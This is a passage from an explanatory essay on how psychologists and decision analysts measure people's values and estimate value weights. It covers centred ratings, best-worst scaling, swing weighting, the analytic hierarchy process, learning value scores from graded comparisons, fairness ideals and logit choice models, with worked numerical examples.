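Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so one score can rise only if others fall. Suppose Petra becomes more traditional and raises her rating of tradition from 3 to 5. Her mean rating rises from 3 to 3.5, so her centred score for benevolence drops from 2 to 1.5, although she cares about benevolence as much as before. The fixed sum also pushes correlations between values downwards. If ten scores have equal variances and always add up to zero, the average correlation between them is −1/9, or about −.11, whatever people's values are like.

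Schwartz recommends centring for most purposes because he thinks trade-offs between values, rather than their absolute levels, guide behaviour. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (2016), Ingwer Borg and Anat Bardi dispute that researchers should do it routinely. They suggest that a person's mean rating may partly measure "value-guidedness", or how much the person lives by values at all. In six samples, the mean correlated at .98 or higher with the first principal component, the dimension along which people's ratings differed most. This dimension accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation in the scores, and centring removes nearly all of that share.

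In European Social Survey data on 54,673 adults, people with higher mean ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of .22) and to feel positive about themselves (.24). Centring reduced the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction from .23 to .11, but strengthened the correlation between tradition and self-rated health from −.10 to −.22.

These results do not show whether the mean measures commitment or a habit of answering in a certain way. A person who tends to agree with everything would rate all ten values highly and also agree that she is always optimistic about her future. Borg and Bardi themselves report a case from personality research that supports the second explanation. Ratings from people with little formal education showed the expected five traits only after researchers corrected for each person's mean. *Personality traits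 and personal values* (2014), a meta-analysis that Bardi co-wrote, advises controlling for differences in scale use.

Centring preserves the differences between a person's ratings, so it suits a researcher who wants to know the relative importance of that person's values. Finding out whether Nadia is more committed to benevolence than Petra requires the raw ratings and a reason to believe that both women mean the same thing by a 5. The Gosling Lab's *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* describes another option, which is to leave the ratings uncentred and include each person's mean as a separate variable in the analysis.

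### Best-worst scaling

Respondents cannot call everything important if they have to choose. In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere invented in 1988, they see small sets of items and pick the best and the worst in each. Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, applied the method to values, so that respondents pick the most and least important value in each set. Suppose Nadia sees every possible set of three from her four values:

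| Set | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, security, achievement | Benevolence | Achievement |
| Benevolence, security, tradition | Benevolence | Tradition |
| Benevolence, achievement, tradition | Benevolence | Tradition |
| Security, achievement, tradition | Security | Tradition |

Each value's score is the number of times she picks it as most important minus the number of times she picks it as least important. Benevolence gets 3, security 1, achievement −1 and tradition −3. The scores also place security above achievement, although she had rated the two equally.

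The scores are evenly spaced because of how the sets were designed. Anyone who answers consistently with this order gets the same numbers, even if tradition matters to them almost as much as achievement. The answers contain information about the distances between values only when people sometimes contradict themselves, which they do more often when two values are similar in importance. A researcher who treats a consistent respondent's scores as value weights is therefore assuming distances that her answers don't show.

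Best-worst tasks are easier than long rankings, and *Review of Best-Worst Scaling Method* reports that respondents finish them in considerably less time than the equivalent ratings. The format also reduces acquiescence and extreme answers. Schwartz has since worked with the method's developers on a version for his narrower values, which Lee, Sneddon and colleagues present in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*. But everyone's scores must add up to zero, as Nadia's four do, so simple best-worst counts have the same limit as centred ratings for comparing people.

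### Recovering absolute strength from forced choices

Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, proposed a way around this limit. They build on Louis Thurstone's model of comparative judgement from the 1920s, in which each item has a fluctuating appeal and people choose whichever item appeals more at that moment. In their version, the appeal of a statement is

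t = μ + λη + ε,

where μ is the statement's general attractiveness, η is how strongly the person holds the value it expresses, λ (the loading) is how much the statement's appeal depends on that value, and ε is random.

Nadia and Omar each choose between a statement about benevolence and an equally attractive one about security. Nadia has η = 1 on both values and Omar has η = 0 on both. If both statements have a loading of 1, the difference in their appeal is 1 − 1 = 0 for Nadia and 0 − 0 = 0 for Omar. Both people therefore choose benevolence half the time, and a researcher couldn't distinguish them however many such choices they made.

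Now suppose the security statement has a loading of 0.5. The difference is still 0 for Omar but is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for Nadia. If the random part of the difference has a standard deviation of 1, she chooses benevolence 69% of the time and he still chooses it 50% of the time. With enough pairs of this kind, the model can estimate that Nadia holds both values more strongly than Omar. This comparison depends on the model's assumption that μ and λ are the same for everyone.

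The method works best when some statements have negative loadings, meaning that they appeal less to people who hold the value. But few people will choose an unflattering statement over a flattering one, so these statements bring back a bias that forced choice was meant to reduce. Paul-Christian Bürkner, Niklas Schulte and Heinz Holling (2019) simulated questionnaires that pair only statements whose loadings have the same sign. The scores allowed valid comparisons between people when the questionnaires measured 30 traits, but not when they measured five or fewer. Few value questionnaires measure as many as 30.

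### Swing weighting

A high rating for sustainability doesn't show how many extra minutes in the car a person would accept to save a litre of fuel. Decision analysts ask about such trade-offs directly. In swing weighting, people judge how much it matters to move from the worst available level of a value to the best. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards describe the method in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986).

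The driver from the earlier example, whose weights are 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability, would go through these steps:

1. The analyst describes an imaginary route as slow as the highway (an efficiency score of −2.1) and as wasteful as the city route (a sustainability score of −2.0).
2. The driver may improve one score to the best level available, either efficiency to −1.8 or sustainability to −1.2. The first swing is worth 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the driver and the second is worth 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the driver improves sustainability.
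3. The analyst gives that swing 100 points and asks how many points the other deserves. An accurate answer is 75, because 0.6 is 75% of 0.8.
4. The analyst divides both numbers by their sum, which gives swing weights of 0.57 for sustainability and 0.43 for efficiency.

Sustainability gets the larger swing weight even though its weight per unit is smaller, because the routes differ more in fuel than in time. Dividing the points by the size of each swing recovers the original weights, which are 75/0.3 = 250 for time and 100/0.8 = 125 for sustainability, a ratio of 2 to 1. A single choice between the two routes could only put an upper limit on this ratio. The extra precision depends on whether the driver can express a feeling as a number, and on the assumption that the driver adds up weighted scores.

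People often pay too little attention to the size of the swing. If the best route improved sustainability by only 0.4, that swing would be worth 0.4, compared with 0.6 for efficiency, so the driver should give efficiency 100 points and sustainability 67. A driver who repeated the old answer, with 100 for sustainability and 75 for efficiency, would appear to weight the two equally per unit. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) found that many people adjust their importance judgements too little, or not at all, when ranges change.

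### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty's *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1980) describes another way to obtain weights, in which people compare two values at a time and say how much more important one is. A score of 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more important, 5 strongly more important and 9 extremely more important, with even numbers in between. Suppose a driver who also cares about safety gives these answers:

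| | Safety | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Efficiency | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Sustainability | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

The driver answers only three questions, and the analyst fills in the reciprocals. Saaty takes the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector, a standard way of finding weights whose ratios fit the answers. With three values, the analyst can get the same result by multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root. This gives 2.47 for safety, 0.87 for efficiency and 0.46 for sustainability, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights in the table.

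The analyst can also check whether the answers are consistent. If safety is three times as important as efficiency, and efficiency twice as important as sustainability, safety should be six times as important as sustainability, but the driver said five. Saaty measures this inconsistency with an index, (λmax − n)/(n − 1), where n is the number of values and λmax is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent. He divides the index by its average for random answers, about 0.58 for three values, and accepts ratios up to about 0.10. Here λmax is 3.004 and the ratio is 0.003. If the driver had rated sustainability twice as important as safety, the three answers would form a cycle and the ratio would be 0.63, so the analyst would ask again.

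A good ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another. The driver may not regard "moderately more important" as three times as important, and a different numerical scale would produce different weights. The questions usually don't specify ranges, so the analyst cannot know whether the driver was thinking of saving two minutes or an hour. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear (1983) showed that adding a copy of an existing option can reverse the ranking of two others in Saaty's original procedure, because it rescales every option's scores whenever the set of options changes.

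The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of values. In *Online Assessment of Value Preferences by Paired Comparisons* (2008), respondents needed 45 graded comparisons to cover every pair of Schwartz's ten values.

### Stability over time

An estimate of someone's value system is of little use a year later if their answers have changed. *Stability and change of basic personal values* (2025) reports how well adolescents kept their position relative to their peers over three years, with correlations ranging from .30 for self-direction in action to .56 for conformity to rules.

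The same paper compares each adolescent's whole profile of values at the beginning and the end. The average similarity was .66, but only .45 for the distinctive part of the profile, which leaves out what an adolescent shares with everyone else. The lower number is more relevant to estimating an individual's value system, because if almost everyone puts benevolence near the top, a researcher can predict that part of a stranger's profile without asking.

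Adults' priorities seem more stable than those of adolescents, who are still forming theirs. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that adults' relative positions on values were nearly as stable over three years as their relative positions on personality traits. But a correlation below 1 between scores at different times can mean either that people changed or that the questionnaire measured them imprecisely. A short scale with an alpha of .6 would produce modest correlations even if nobody had changed.

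### Measured values and behaviour

Psychologists also check value scores against what people do. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) chose everyday behaviours that should each mainly express one of the ten values, and compared how often people performed them with how important they considered that value. The relation was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

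Their explanation is that social norms partly hide the effect of values. People help their friends whether or not they put benevolence first, because others expect it, but nobody is expected to seek out thrills. So an observer can learn more about people's values from behaviour that norms neither require nor forbid.

The method tends to produce high correlations because researchers pick behaviours for their link to a value. Correlations with ordinary survey items are lower. In Borg and Bardi's European data, tradition correlated at .27 with attending religious services, and hedonism at .21 with meeting friends, relatives or colleagues. A correlation of .27 means differences in tradition scores account for about 7% of the variation in attendance. These correlations describe differences between people, so they do not show how often a person's top value determines what they choose.

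A weak correlation does not prove that values are irrelevant. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, discuss behaviours that opposite values can motivate in different people. If some donors give out of concern for others and some to gain status, the two effects can cancel out, and donations may correlate with neither value. To study single actions, Skimina and colleagues asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had just been doing and how important various values were to them while doing it. They found meaningful links between values and actions across 9,416 actions, although participants reported both themselves.

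*Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024), a much larger study, found a similar ambiguity. It combines four datasets with 176,216 people in 78 countries, and covers motives and personality traits as well as values. Concern for others generally went with more prosocial and less antisocial behaviour and attitudes, while a focus on oneself tended to go with more of both kinds. Generous behaviour is therefore some evidence of concern for others, but it doesn't rule out self-interest.

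*Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (2021) reports that the link between a value and behaviour is stronger among people who consider the value important than among those who do not. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found the same pattern for behaviour one and two years later, in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults. Predicting someone's behaviour therefore depends more on correctly identifying their most important values than their least important ones.

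### Social desirability

Respondents may claim the values they think they should have. Centring does not correct this, because the wish to look good raises some ratings more than others. If Omar exaggerates his concern for benevolence by one point, his mean rises by 0.25, so his centred score for benevolence is 0.75 too high and his other three scores are each 0.25 too low. Forced choices help only if the options are equally flattering, since otherwise a respondent can still pick the more admirable one.

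A tendency to give respectable answers may itself reflect a person's values. Someone who values conformity wants to meet other people's expectations, including in a survey. A statistical correction for social desirability would then remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. Borg and Bardi cite a longitudinal study in which Jia He and Fons van de Vijver advise against such corrections because response styles overlap with personality and values.

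Researchers can also ask people who know the respondent to rate his values. *Value structure and priorities* describes a study by Lee, Ashton and colleagues (2009) in which self-ratings and other people's ratings agreed about as well on the two main dimensions of Schwartz's circle as on basic personality traits, but less well on the ten separate values. This is good evidence that self-ratings are not just flattery, but it supports broad statements, such as that someone puts others before personal success, better than a full ranking of values. Friends may also base their ratings partly on what the respondent says about himself.

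### Values without a context

Liscio and colleagues complain that general value lists are too generic, and this criticism applies to most of these questionnaires. Howes and Gifford (2009), in *Stable or Dynamic Value Importance?*, presented 276 residents with a realistic conflict between values in an environmental dispute and found that how important they judged the values to be varied with the situation. A respondent's general score for security may therefore be a poor guide to her view of a particular flood barrier.

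Schwartz deliberately leaves out context because he defines basic values as goals that apply across situations. He accepts that a person's priorities in one setting may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can change the instructions to ask about values at work or in the family. Skimina and colleagues distinguish value traits, a person's general priorities, from value states, the priorities active at a given moment. Someone with a strong benevolence trait is quicker to respond when a situation calls for kindness, but does not act kindly on every occasion.

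This reply supports using general questionnaires to predict patterns of behaviour over months, but not to predict a single decision. An official deciding how high to build the flood barrier would do better with swing weights for the levels of safety and cost on offer. She could learn little from those weights about any other project, and they would still be based on answers to a hypothetical question, which may differ from what residents would accept if they had to pay.

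## Scoring options on each value

A driver's choice of route 2 is evidence of how the driver weights efficiency and sustainability only once someone has scored both routes on both values. With the scores used so far, the choice shows that the driver gives efficiency at most 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as much weight as sustainability.

Now suppose the city route is also shorter, and another modeller scores sustainability by distance driven instead of fuel burned. The city route is then better on both values, so no positive weights can explain why the driver took the highway.

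An inexplicable choice like this would show the modeller that something is wrong with the scores. But many scoring errors don't produce inexplicable choices, because a different weight can compensate for them, as it did when the unit of fuel changed. Researchers therefore have to get the scores from a source other than the choices they want to explain.

### Where scores come from

Some scores come from measured attributes. In a simulation of route choice on part of Shanghai's road network, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score sustainability by fuel and efficiency by travel time, as in the two-route example. A modeller still has to decide what to measure. For comfort, their third value, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that faster roads are less comfortable, so a stretch of primary road reduces comfort 30 times as much as an equally long residential street. This would score comfort backwards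 for a driver who finds main roads more relaxing than streets full of parked cars.

When a value has no obvious measure, experts can set the scores by hand. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also use a simulation of a burning high-rise, in which a firefighter's actions have scores for professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). Containing a fire scores 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity. Evacuating people scores 1 on proximity, but its professionalism score drops by 0.2 with each step up in the fire's intensity.

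The simulation needs 16,800 scores (seven actions in 1,200 possible situations, each scored on two values), so its designers wrote general rules instead of entering each score individually. Such rules are easy to get wrong. For example, the paper describes evacuation as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but the printed rule subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter knows the building well.

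*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing methods for requiring people to give every possible decision a numerical score on every value. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues use a yes-or-no table of which options serve which values, which takes less effort but doesn't show how much each option serves a value.

The scores can also come from comparisons. An expert says which of two trips is more sustainable, without saying which she would take or how much she cares about sustainability. This keeps the meaning of the value separate from its importance. A function learned from these comparisons can then score trips from features such as fuel consumption, including trips that nobody has compared.

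### Learning from graded comparisons

The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues requires experts to say how much better one option is. For each pair of options a and b, the expert gives a grade y between 0 and 1, which should equal

y = exp(A(a)) / [exp(A(a)) + exp(A(b))],

where A(a) is the score of option a on the value in question. A grade of 0.5 means that the options serve the value equally well, and a grade close to 1 means that a serves it much better. Statisticians know this formula as the Bradley-Terry model and usually interpret y as the probability that a wins the comparison. Here it is a fixed measure of how far apart the options are.

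The grade y depends only on the difference between the two scores. Route 1 leads by 0.3 on efficiency, which gives y = 0.57, and trails by 0.8 on sustainability, which gives y = 0.31. Given the grade, the difference is ln(y/(1 − y)).

The computer starts with arbitrary scores and uses the same formula to calculate the grade p that they imply for each pair. It then adjusts the scores, step by step, to reduce the loss

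L = −average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Each pair adds least to the loss when p equals y. In the efficiency comparison, the loss is 0.693 if the two routes have equal scores, 0.682 if their scores differ by 0.3, and 0.739 if they differ by 1. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the correct difference of 0.3.

### Why "better" is not enough

Suppose the expert says only that route 1 is more efficient, and the computer records this as y = 1. The loss is 0.55 if route 1 scores 0.3 higher than the other route, 0.31 if it scores 1 higher, and 0.05 if it scores 3 higher. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the expert's answer cannot determine the size of the gap.

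The size of the differences between scores matters once someone combines the values. If route 1, through the city, scores 1 on efficiency and 0 on sustainability, and route 2 scores 0 and 1, the scores match the expert's ranking of the routes on each value. But with the driver's weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability, route 1 would total 2 and route 2 would total 1, so the model would wrongly predict that the driver goes through the city.

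Watching people who pursue a single value provides even less information. If someone who cares only about sustainability always picks a over b and c, a researcher learns that a is the most sustainable option but not how b compares with c.

In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use only three answers to compare two options on a value: more aligned, less aligned or equally aligned. They learn the scores and the value systems together, from these answers and people's overall preferences between the options. Those preferences contain some information about trade-offs, but they depend on weights multiplied by scores, so they are not enough on their own to tell whether a large effect comes from a large weight or a large difference in scores.

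### What graded comparisons guarantee

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about when graded comparisons are sufficient. Proposition 1 is that the learned scores on a value differ from the true ones only by a constant if the computer's function can represent the true scores, the computer has found the lowest possible loss, and a chain of comparisons connects any two options in the data. For example, the computer might learn efficiency scores of −0.8 and −1.1 for two routes whose true scores are −1.8 and −2.1. Both learned scores are 1 higher than the true ones, so no choice between the routes changes.

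If experts compare city routes only with city routes and highways only with highways, no chain links the two groups. Each group can then end up with its own constant, which makes comparisons between the groups meaningless. The guarantee also covers only options that appear in the data.

Under Proposition 2, the learned scores may differ from the true ones by a separate constant for each value and by a positive scale factor b, which must be the same for all values. When the values are combined, the learned and true scores then rank the options identically for every possible set of weights. Exact grades meet this condition with b = 1.

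Proposition 3 extends the guarantee to options outside the data if the true scores are a weighted sum of p known features. In the best case, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen options are enough to recover the function exactly. The unknowns are the p coefficients and the constant from Proposition 1. Each option supplies one equation, and the options' features must not duplicate one another. For example, if the features are fuel, discomfort and travel time, four routes can be enough.

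Researchers rarely know whether the true scores have this simple form, or which options to compare. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 7,000 comparisons per value in the road network simulation and 10,000 in the fire simulation, and the learned scores came close to the true ones in both.

### A common scale

The two routes show what goes wrong if the values have different scale factors. Here the computer has doubled the efficiency scores but left the sustainability scores alone:

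| | Efficiency, doubled | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) | Total with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | −3.6 | −2.0 | −9.2 | −5.6 |
| Route 2 | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.6 | −5.4 |

With the old weights of (2, 1), the model now predicts route 1. With weights of (1, 1), it gives the same totals as before and correctly predicts route 2. As with the unit of fuel earlier, the statement "efficiency matters twice as much to her" has no meaning without units.

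Human experts may struggle to keep to a common scale. In the simulations, the researchers calculated the grades from true scores they already knew, but an expert who grades fuel and time has to decide how much fuel saved is as big a difference as ten minutes. She can't base that decision on which matters more, because the weights are supposed to measure that. She has to choose a convention, and the weights depend on her choice.

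Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest an easier substitute for exact grades, in which people rate each option on a scale and the computer inserts the ratings into the Bradley-Terry formula. The values could then easily stop sharing a common scale. Suppose raters use the full five-point scale for each value, giving the better route 5 and the worse one 1. The differences of 0.3 on efficiency and 0.8 on sustainability both become 4. With weights of (2, 1), route 1 now wins by 11 to 7, although the driver prefers route 2.

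### Weights and ranges

Decision analysts often stretch the scores in this way on purpose, giving the worst available option 0 and the best 10 on each attribute. Each attribute's weight must then change in proportion to the range of the options on that attribute, as in swing weighting.

People tend to adjust their weights too little. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found a larger bias when people directly stated the ratio between two weights than when the researchers derived the weights by regression. Their adjustment index equals 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 in that study, with a mean of 0.34.

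Other studies mostly agree. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) found almost no adjustment, and Monat cites work by Beattie and Baron in which five out of six experiments found none. The way researchers ask about importance makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when people simply stated how important each attribute was, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs. Fischer argues that people take the range into account to the extent that a task makes them compare differences on one attribute with differences on another.

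Monat shows how this can lead to a bad decision. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a scale from 0 to 10 stretched to fit these prices, the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, although they differ by only $200. The cheapest car wins by 7.0 points to 3.0 over the most expensive, which is the best on everything except price. If the buyer adjusts the weights as much as Fischer's participants did with swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9. With a full adjustment, the most expensive car wins easily.

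When the buyer said that price was important, she was probably thinking of car prices in general and not of $200, so she may not have been mistaken about her values. Monat recommends fixing the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the person can realistically imagine, without changing the importance weights. But people may imagine different extremes, in which case their weights are on different scales. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than those based on other ranges.

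### When people mean different things by a value

So far, everyone has agreed on what efficiency and sustainability mean. Fairness is harder. Suppose that Lena and Marek share a flat with Jo, who did extra chores last month. They can divide next month's chores equally or give Jo fewer in return. Lena thinks fairness means equal shares, while Marek thinks it means reciprocity:

| | Convenience | Fairness as equal shares | Fairness as reciprocity |
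|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rota | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rota that repays Jo | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Lena and Marek both give convenience and fairness a weight of 1. Lena prefers the equal rota, by 4 to 3, and Marek prefers to repay Jo, by 5 to 2. A researcher who scores fairness as equal shares will misread Marek. On that scoring, he would choose to repay Jo only if he gave convenience more than twice the weight of fairness, so he seems to care little about fairness when he actually disagrees with Lena about what it requires.

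A different choice could expose the error. If repaying Jo were also less convenient, Marek would still prefer it, and no positive weights would fit that choice under the equal-shares scoring. The researcher could also ask him which rota is fairer.

Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2005), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, designed an experiment to separate people's idea of fairness from the weight they give it. Students in Norway invested money, which doubled or quadrupled depending on a randomly assigned rate of return. Each then proposed how to split the combined proceeds with another student. Strict egalitarians consider equal shares fair, liberal egalitarians want shares in proportion to the investments, and libertarians think each person should keep what they produced. In the model, a student's best proposal is to keep

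m + γ/β,

where m is what the student's ideal entitles them to, γ is the weight on income and β is the weight on fairness.

Suppose that Sofia and her partner each invest 200 kroner, which become 800 for her and 400 for him, and she proposes to keep 900 of the 1,200. Two explanations fit this proposal equally well. If she is an egalitarian of either kind, she considers 600 her fair share and takes 300 more than that. If she is a libertarian, she considers 800 her fair share and takes only 100 more, so her weight on fairness, relative to income, is three times as large as it would be if she were an egalitarian.

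To tell the explanations apart, the researcher needs a situation in which all the ideals agree. If Sofia and another partner each turn 100 kroner into 400, every ideal gives her 400 of the 800. The egalitarian explanation predicts she will keep 700, and the libertarian one predicts 500. Each student in the experiment made proposals with two partners, one who had the same rate of return and one who had a different rate.

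This comparison assumes that Sofia has the same ideal both times. Cappelen and colleagues also tested for "moral wriggling", in which people wait until they know the situation to choose a fairness ideal that suits them.

### Can everyone share one set of scores?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a society understand the values similarly enough for one grounding function to represent them all. They consider this reasonable in some fields, such as medicine, where people broadly agree on what autonomy and beneficence mean. Their 2025 paper adds the sociological argument that people grow up surrounded by shared values and then decide which to endorse or abandon. The assumption also keeps people's weights comparable.

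They concede that it may fail in multicultural societies, but people can disagree just as deeply within one culture. Cappelen and colleagues interpret much of the left-right dispute as a disagreement about how much differences in effort and talent should affect incomes, and both sides would say they care about fairness.

Researchers can test the assumption by asking people to compare options on a single value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define the coherence of a set of scores as the share of each person's comparisons that the scores reproduce, averaged over everyone. A coherence of 1 means the scores agree with every answer. Because coherence is an average, it can be high even when the scores fit a minority poorly. If 90 people share Lena's idea of fairness and ten share Marek's, Lena's scores can contradict half of the answers from Marek's group and still have a coherence of 0.95.

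Giving each person their own scores would represent Marek correctly, but it would require many more comparisons from him, and his weight on fairness would no longer be comparable with Lena's. Another solution is to treat equal shares and reciprocity as two values, each with its own weight. Lena and Marek could then share scores, and their disagreement would appear as a difference in weights, but this would require estimating one more weight from each person's choices.

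## Estimating value weights from single choices

If the driver always picks the route with the higher total, taking route 2 means that efficiency has less than 8/3 times the weight of sustainability. This limit is easier to compare with those from other trips if the weights sum to one, with w on efficiency and 1 − w on sustainability. The limit is then w < 8/11, or about 0.73.

### Narrowing the interval

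Other trips offer other trade-offs. In general, if the faster route leads by a on efficiency and the cleaner route leads by b on sustainability, the driver takes the faster one only if aw is greater than b(1 − w), so w must be above b/(a + b). Here are five trips by a driver whose true w is 2/3, which corresponds to weights of (2, 1):

| Trip | Efficiency lead of the faster route | Sustainability lead of the cleaner route | Choice | Implied w |
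|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Cleaner | Below 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Faster | Above 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Faster | Above 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Cleaner | Below 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Faster | Above 0.33 |

After the second trip, the researcher knows that efficiency has the larger weight on these scales. After the fourth, w must lie between 0.60 and 0.70, so one unit of efficiency is worth between 1.5 and 2.3 units of sustainability. The fifth trip doesn't narrow this range, because anyone with a w in it would have taken the faster route. A trip on which one route is both faster and cleaner wouldn't narrow it either.

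To shrink the interval to a point, the researcher would need trips with thresholds ever closer to 2/3 on both sides. A researcher who can invent the trips can get close quickly by always setting the threshold at the midpoint of the remaining interval. Ten such questions narrow w to a range about 0.001 wide. But someone who only observes a driver is limited to the trade-offs the road network offers, which may all have thresholds far from 2/3. More values make the problem harder. With three values, the possible weights form a triangle, and each choice rules out the weights on one side of a straight line through it.

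### Adding noise

Suppose the driver faces routes 1 and 2 again and this time takes route 1. This choice requires w to be above 0.73, but trip 4 requires it to be below 0.70, so no weights fit all the choices. People often choose differently when they face the same options twice, and a model without noise cannot account for this.

The random utility model adds a random term to each option's total. The version that economists use most comes from Daniel McFadden, who received a Nobel Prize in 2000 for his work on choices among separate alternatives. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which first appeared as a working paper and then in a book in 1974, set out the model now called conditional logit. The utility of route i is

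Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ,

where Vᵢ is the weighted sum of the route's scores and εᵢ is the random term. The driver takes the route with the higher U. McFadden assumed that the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that ε is below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ).

This assumption leads to a simple formula. Let d = V₂ − V₁ be route 2's lead before the noise. For a given value x of ε₂, route 2 wins if ε₁ is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ᵈ⁾). Averaging this over all possible values of x gives

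P(route 2) = ∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) dx = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The last step follows from substituting u = e⁻ˣ, which leaves the integral of exp(−u(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) from zero to infinity. The result is the formula Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use to grade comparisons, but here it gives the probability of a choice.

With weights of (2, 1), route 2 leads by −5.4 − (−5.6) = 0.2, so the driver takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.55. If the noise is normally distributed, as Thurstone assumed, and has the same spread, the probability is 0.54.

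To estimate the weights, the researcher looks for those that make the observed choices most probable. The log-likelihood of a set of weights is the sum, over all choices, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the option the driver took. Suppose the driver takes route 2 on six of ten trips. The log-likelihood is then 6 ln P + 4 ln(1 − P), where P is the probability of route 2:

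| Weights (efficiency, sustainability) | Lead of route 2 | Probability of route 2 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2.1 | 0.89 | −9.56 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 | −6.74 |
| (2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.55 | −6.78 |
| (3, 1) | −0.1 | 0.48 | −7.04 |

Without noise, a single choice of route 2 ruled out (3, 1). With noise, (3, 1) remains plausible, because the ten choices are only 1.3 times as probable under (2, 1) as under (3, 1). They are 16 times as probable under (2, 1) as under (1, 3), which seems to be strong evidence that the driver does not put sustainability first.

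### Weights and consistency

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Weights of (1, 3) fit badly because they imply that the driver takes route 2 on 89% of trips. But weights of (0.1, 0.3), which have the same ratio, reduce route 2's lead to 0.21 and its probability to 0.55, and fit the choices about as well as (2, 1) does. The ten trips therefore count against the driver putting sustainability first only if we assume that the driver chooses consistently.

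To separate the two, the model needs a second parameter, μ, for how consistently the driver chooses:

P(route 2) = 1/(1 + e^(−μd)).

A larger μ means less noise. As μ approaches zero, the driver picks each route half the time regardless of the scores, and as μ grows without limit, the driver always takes the better route. The lead d is a weighted sum, so μ always appears multiplied by the weights. Bierlaire concludes in *Derivation of the logit model* that only these products are identifiable. For example, weights of (2, 1) with μ = 1 and weights of (4, 2) with μ = 0.5 give every choice the same probability, so no amount of choice data could distinguish them.

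Researchers therefore usually set μ to 1 and estimate the weights, whose absolute sizes then have no meaning by themselves. If one driver's estimates are (2, 1) and another's are (4, 2), both would give up two units of sustainability for one of efficiency. The second driver's weights may be larger only because that driver chooses more consistently, not because they care twice as much about everything. If the researcher rescales both sets of weights to (2/3, 1/3), μ is 3 for the first driver and 6 for the second.

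Bierlaire warns that the scale exists even though it isn't identifiable, and that researchers have to remember this when they apply a model in a new setting. A driver may choose more consistently in an online survey than in morning traffic. The ratio of the weights could then carry over from the survey to the road, even though the predicted probabilities are too extreme.

The estimated ratios are reliable only if the noise is equally large for every kind of choice. Suppose the driver has weights of (2, 1) and faces two kinds of trip many times. In choices between routes 1 and 2, μ is 1. On trips like trip 2 in the first table, where both leads are 0.5, the driver pays less attention and μ is 0.5. A researcher who assumes that μ is always 1 will estimate weights of (1.2, 0.7), a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.

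### Why one pair of options is not enough

A lecture on the subject, *Logit Model*, rewrites the two-option formula in terms of log odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P). The log odds equal the weighted sum of the differences between the options. For routes 1 and 2, with efficiency weight e and sustainability weight s,

ln[P/(1 − P)] = 0.8s − 0.3e.

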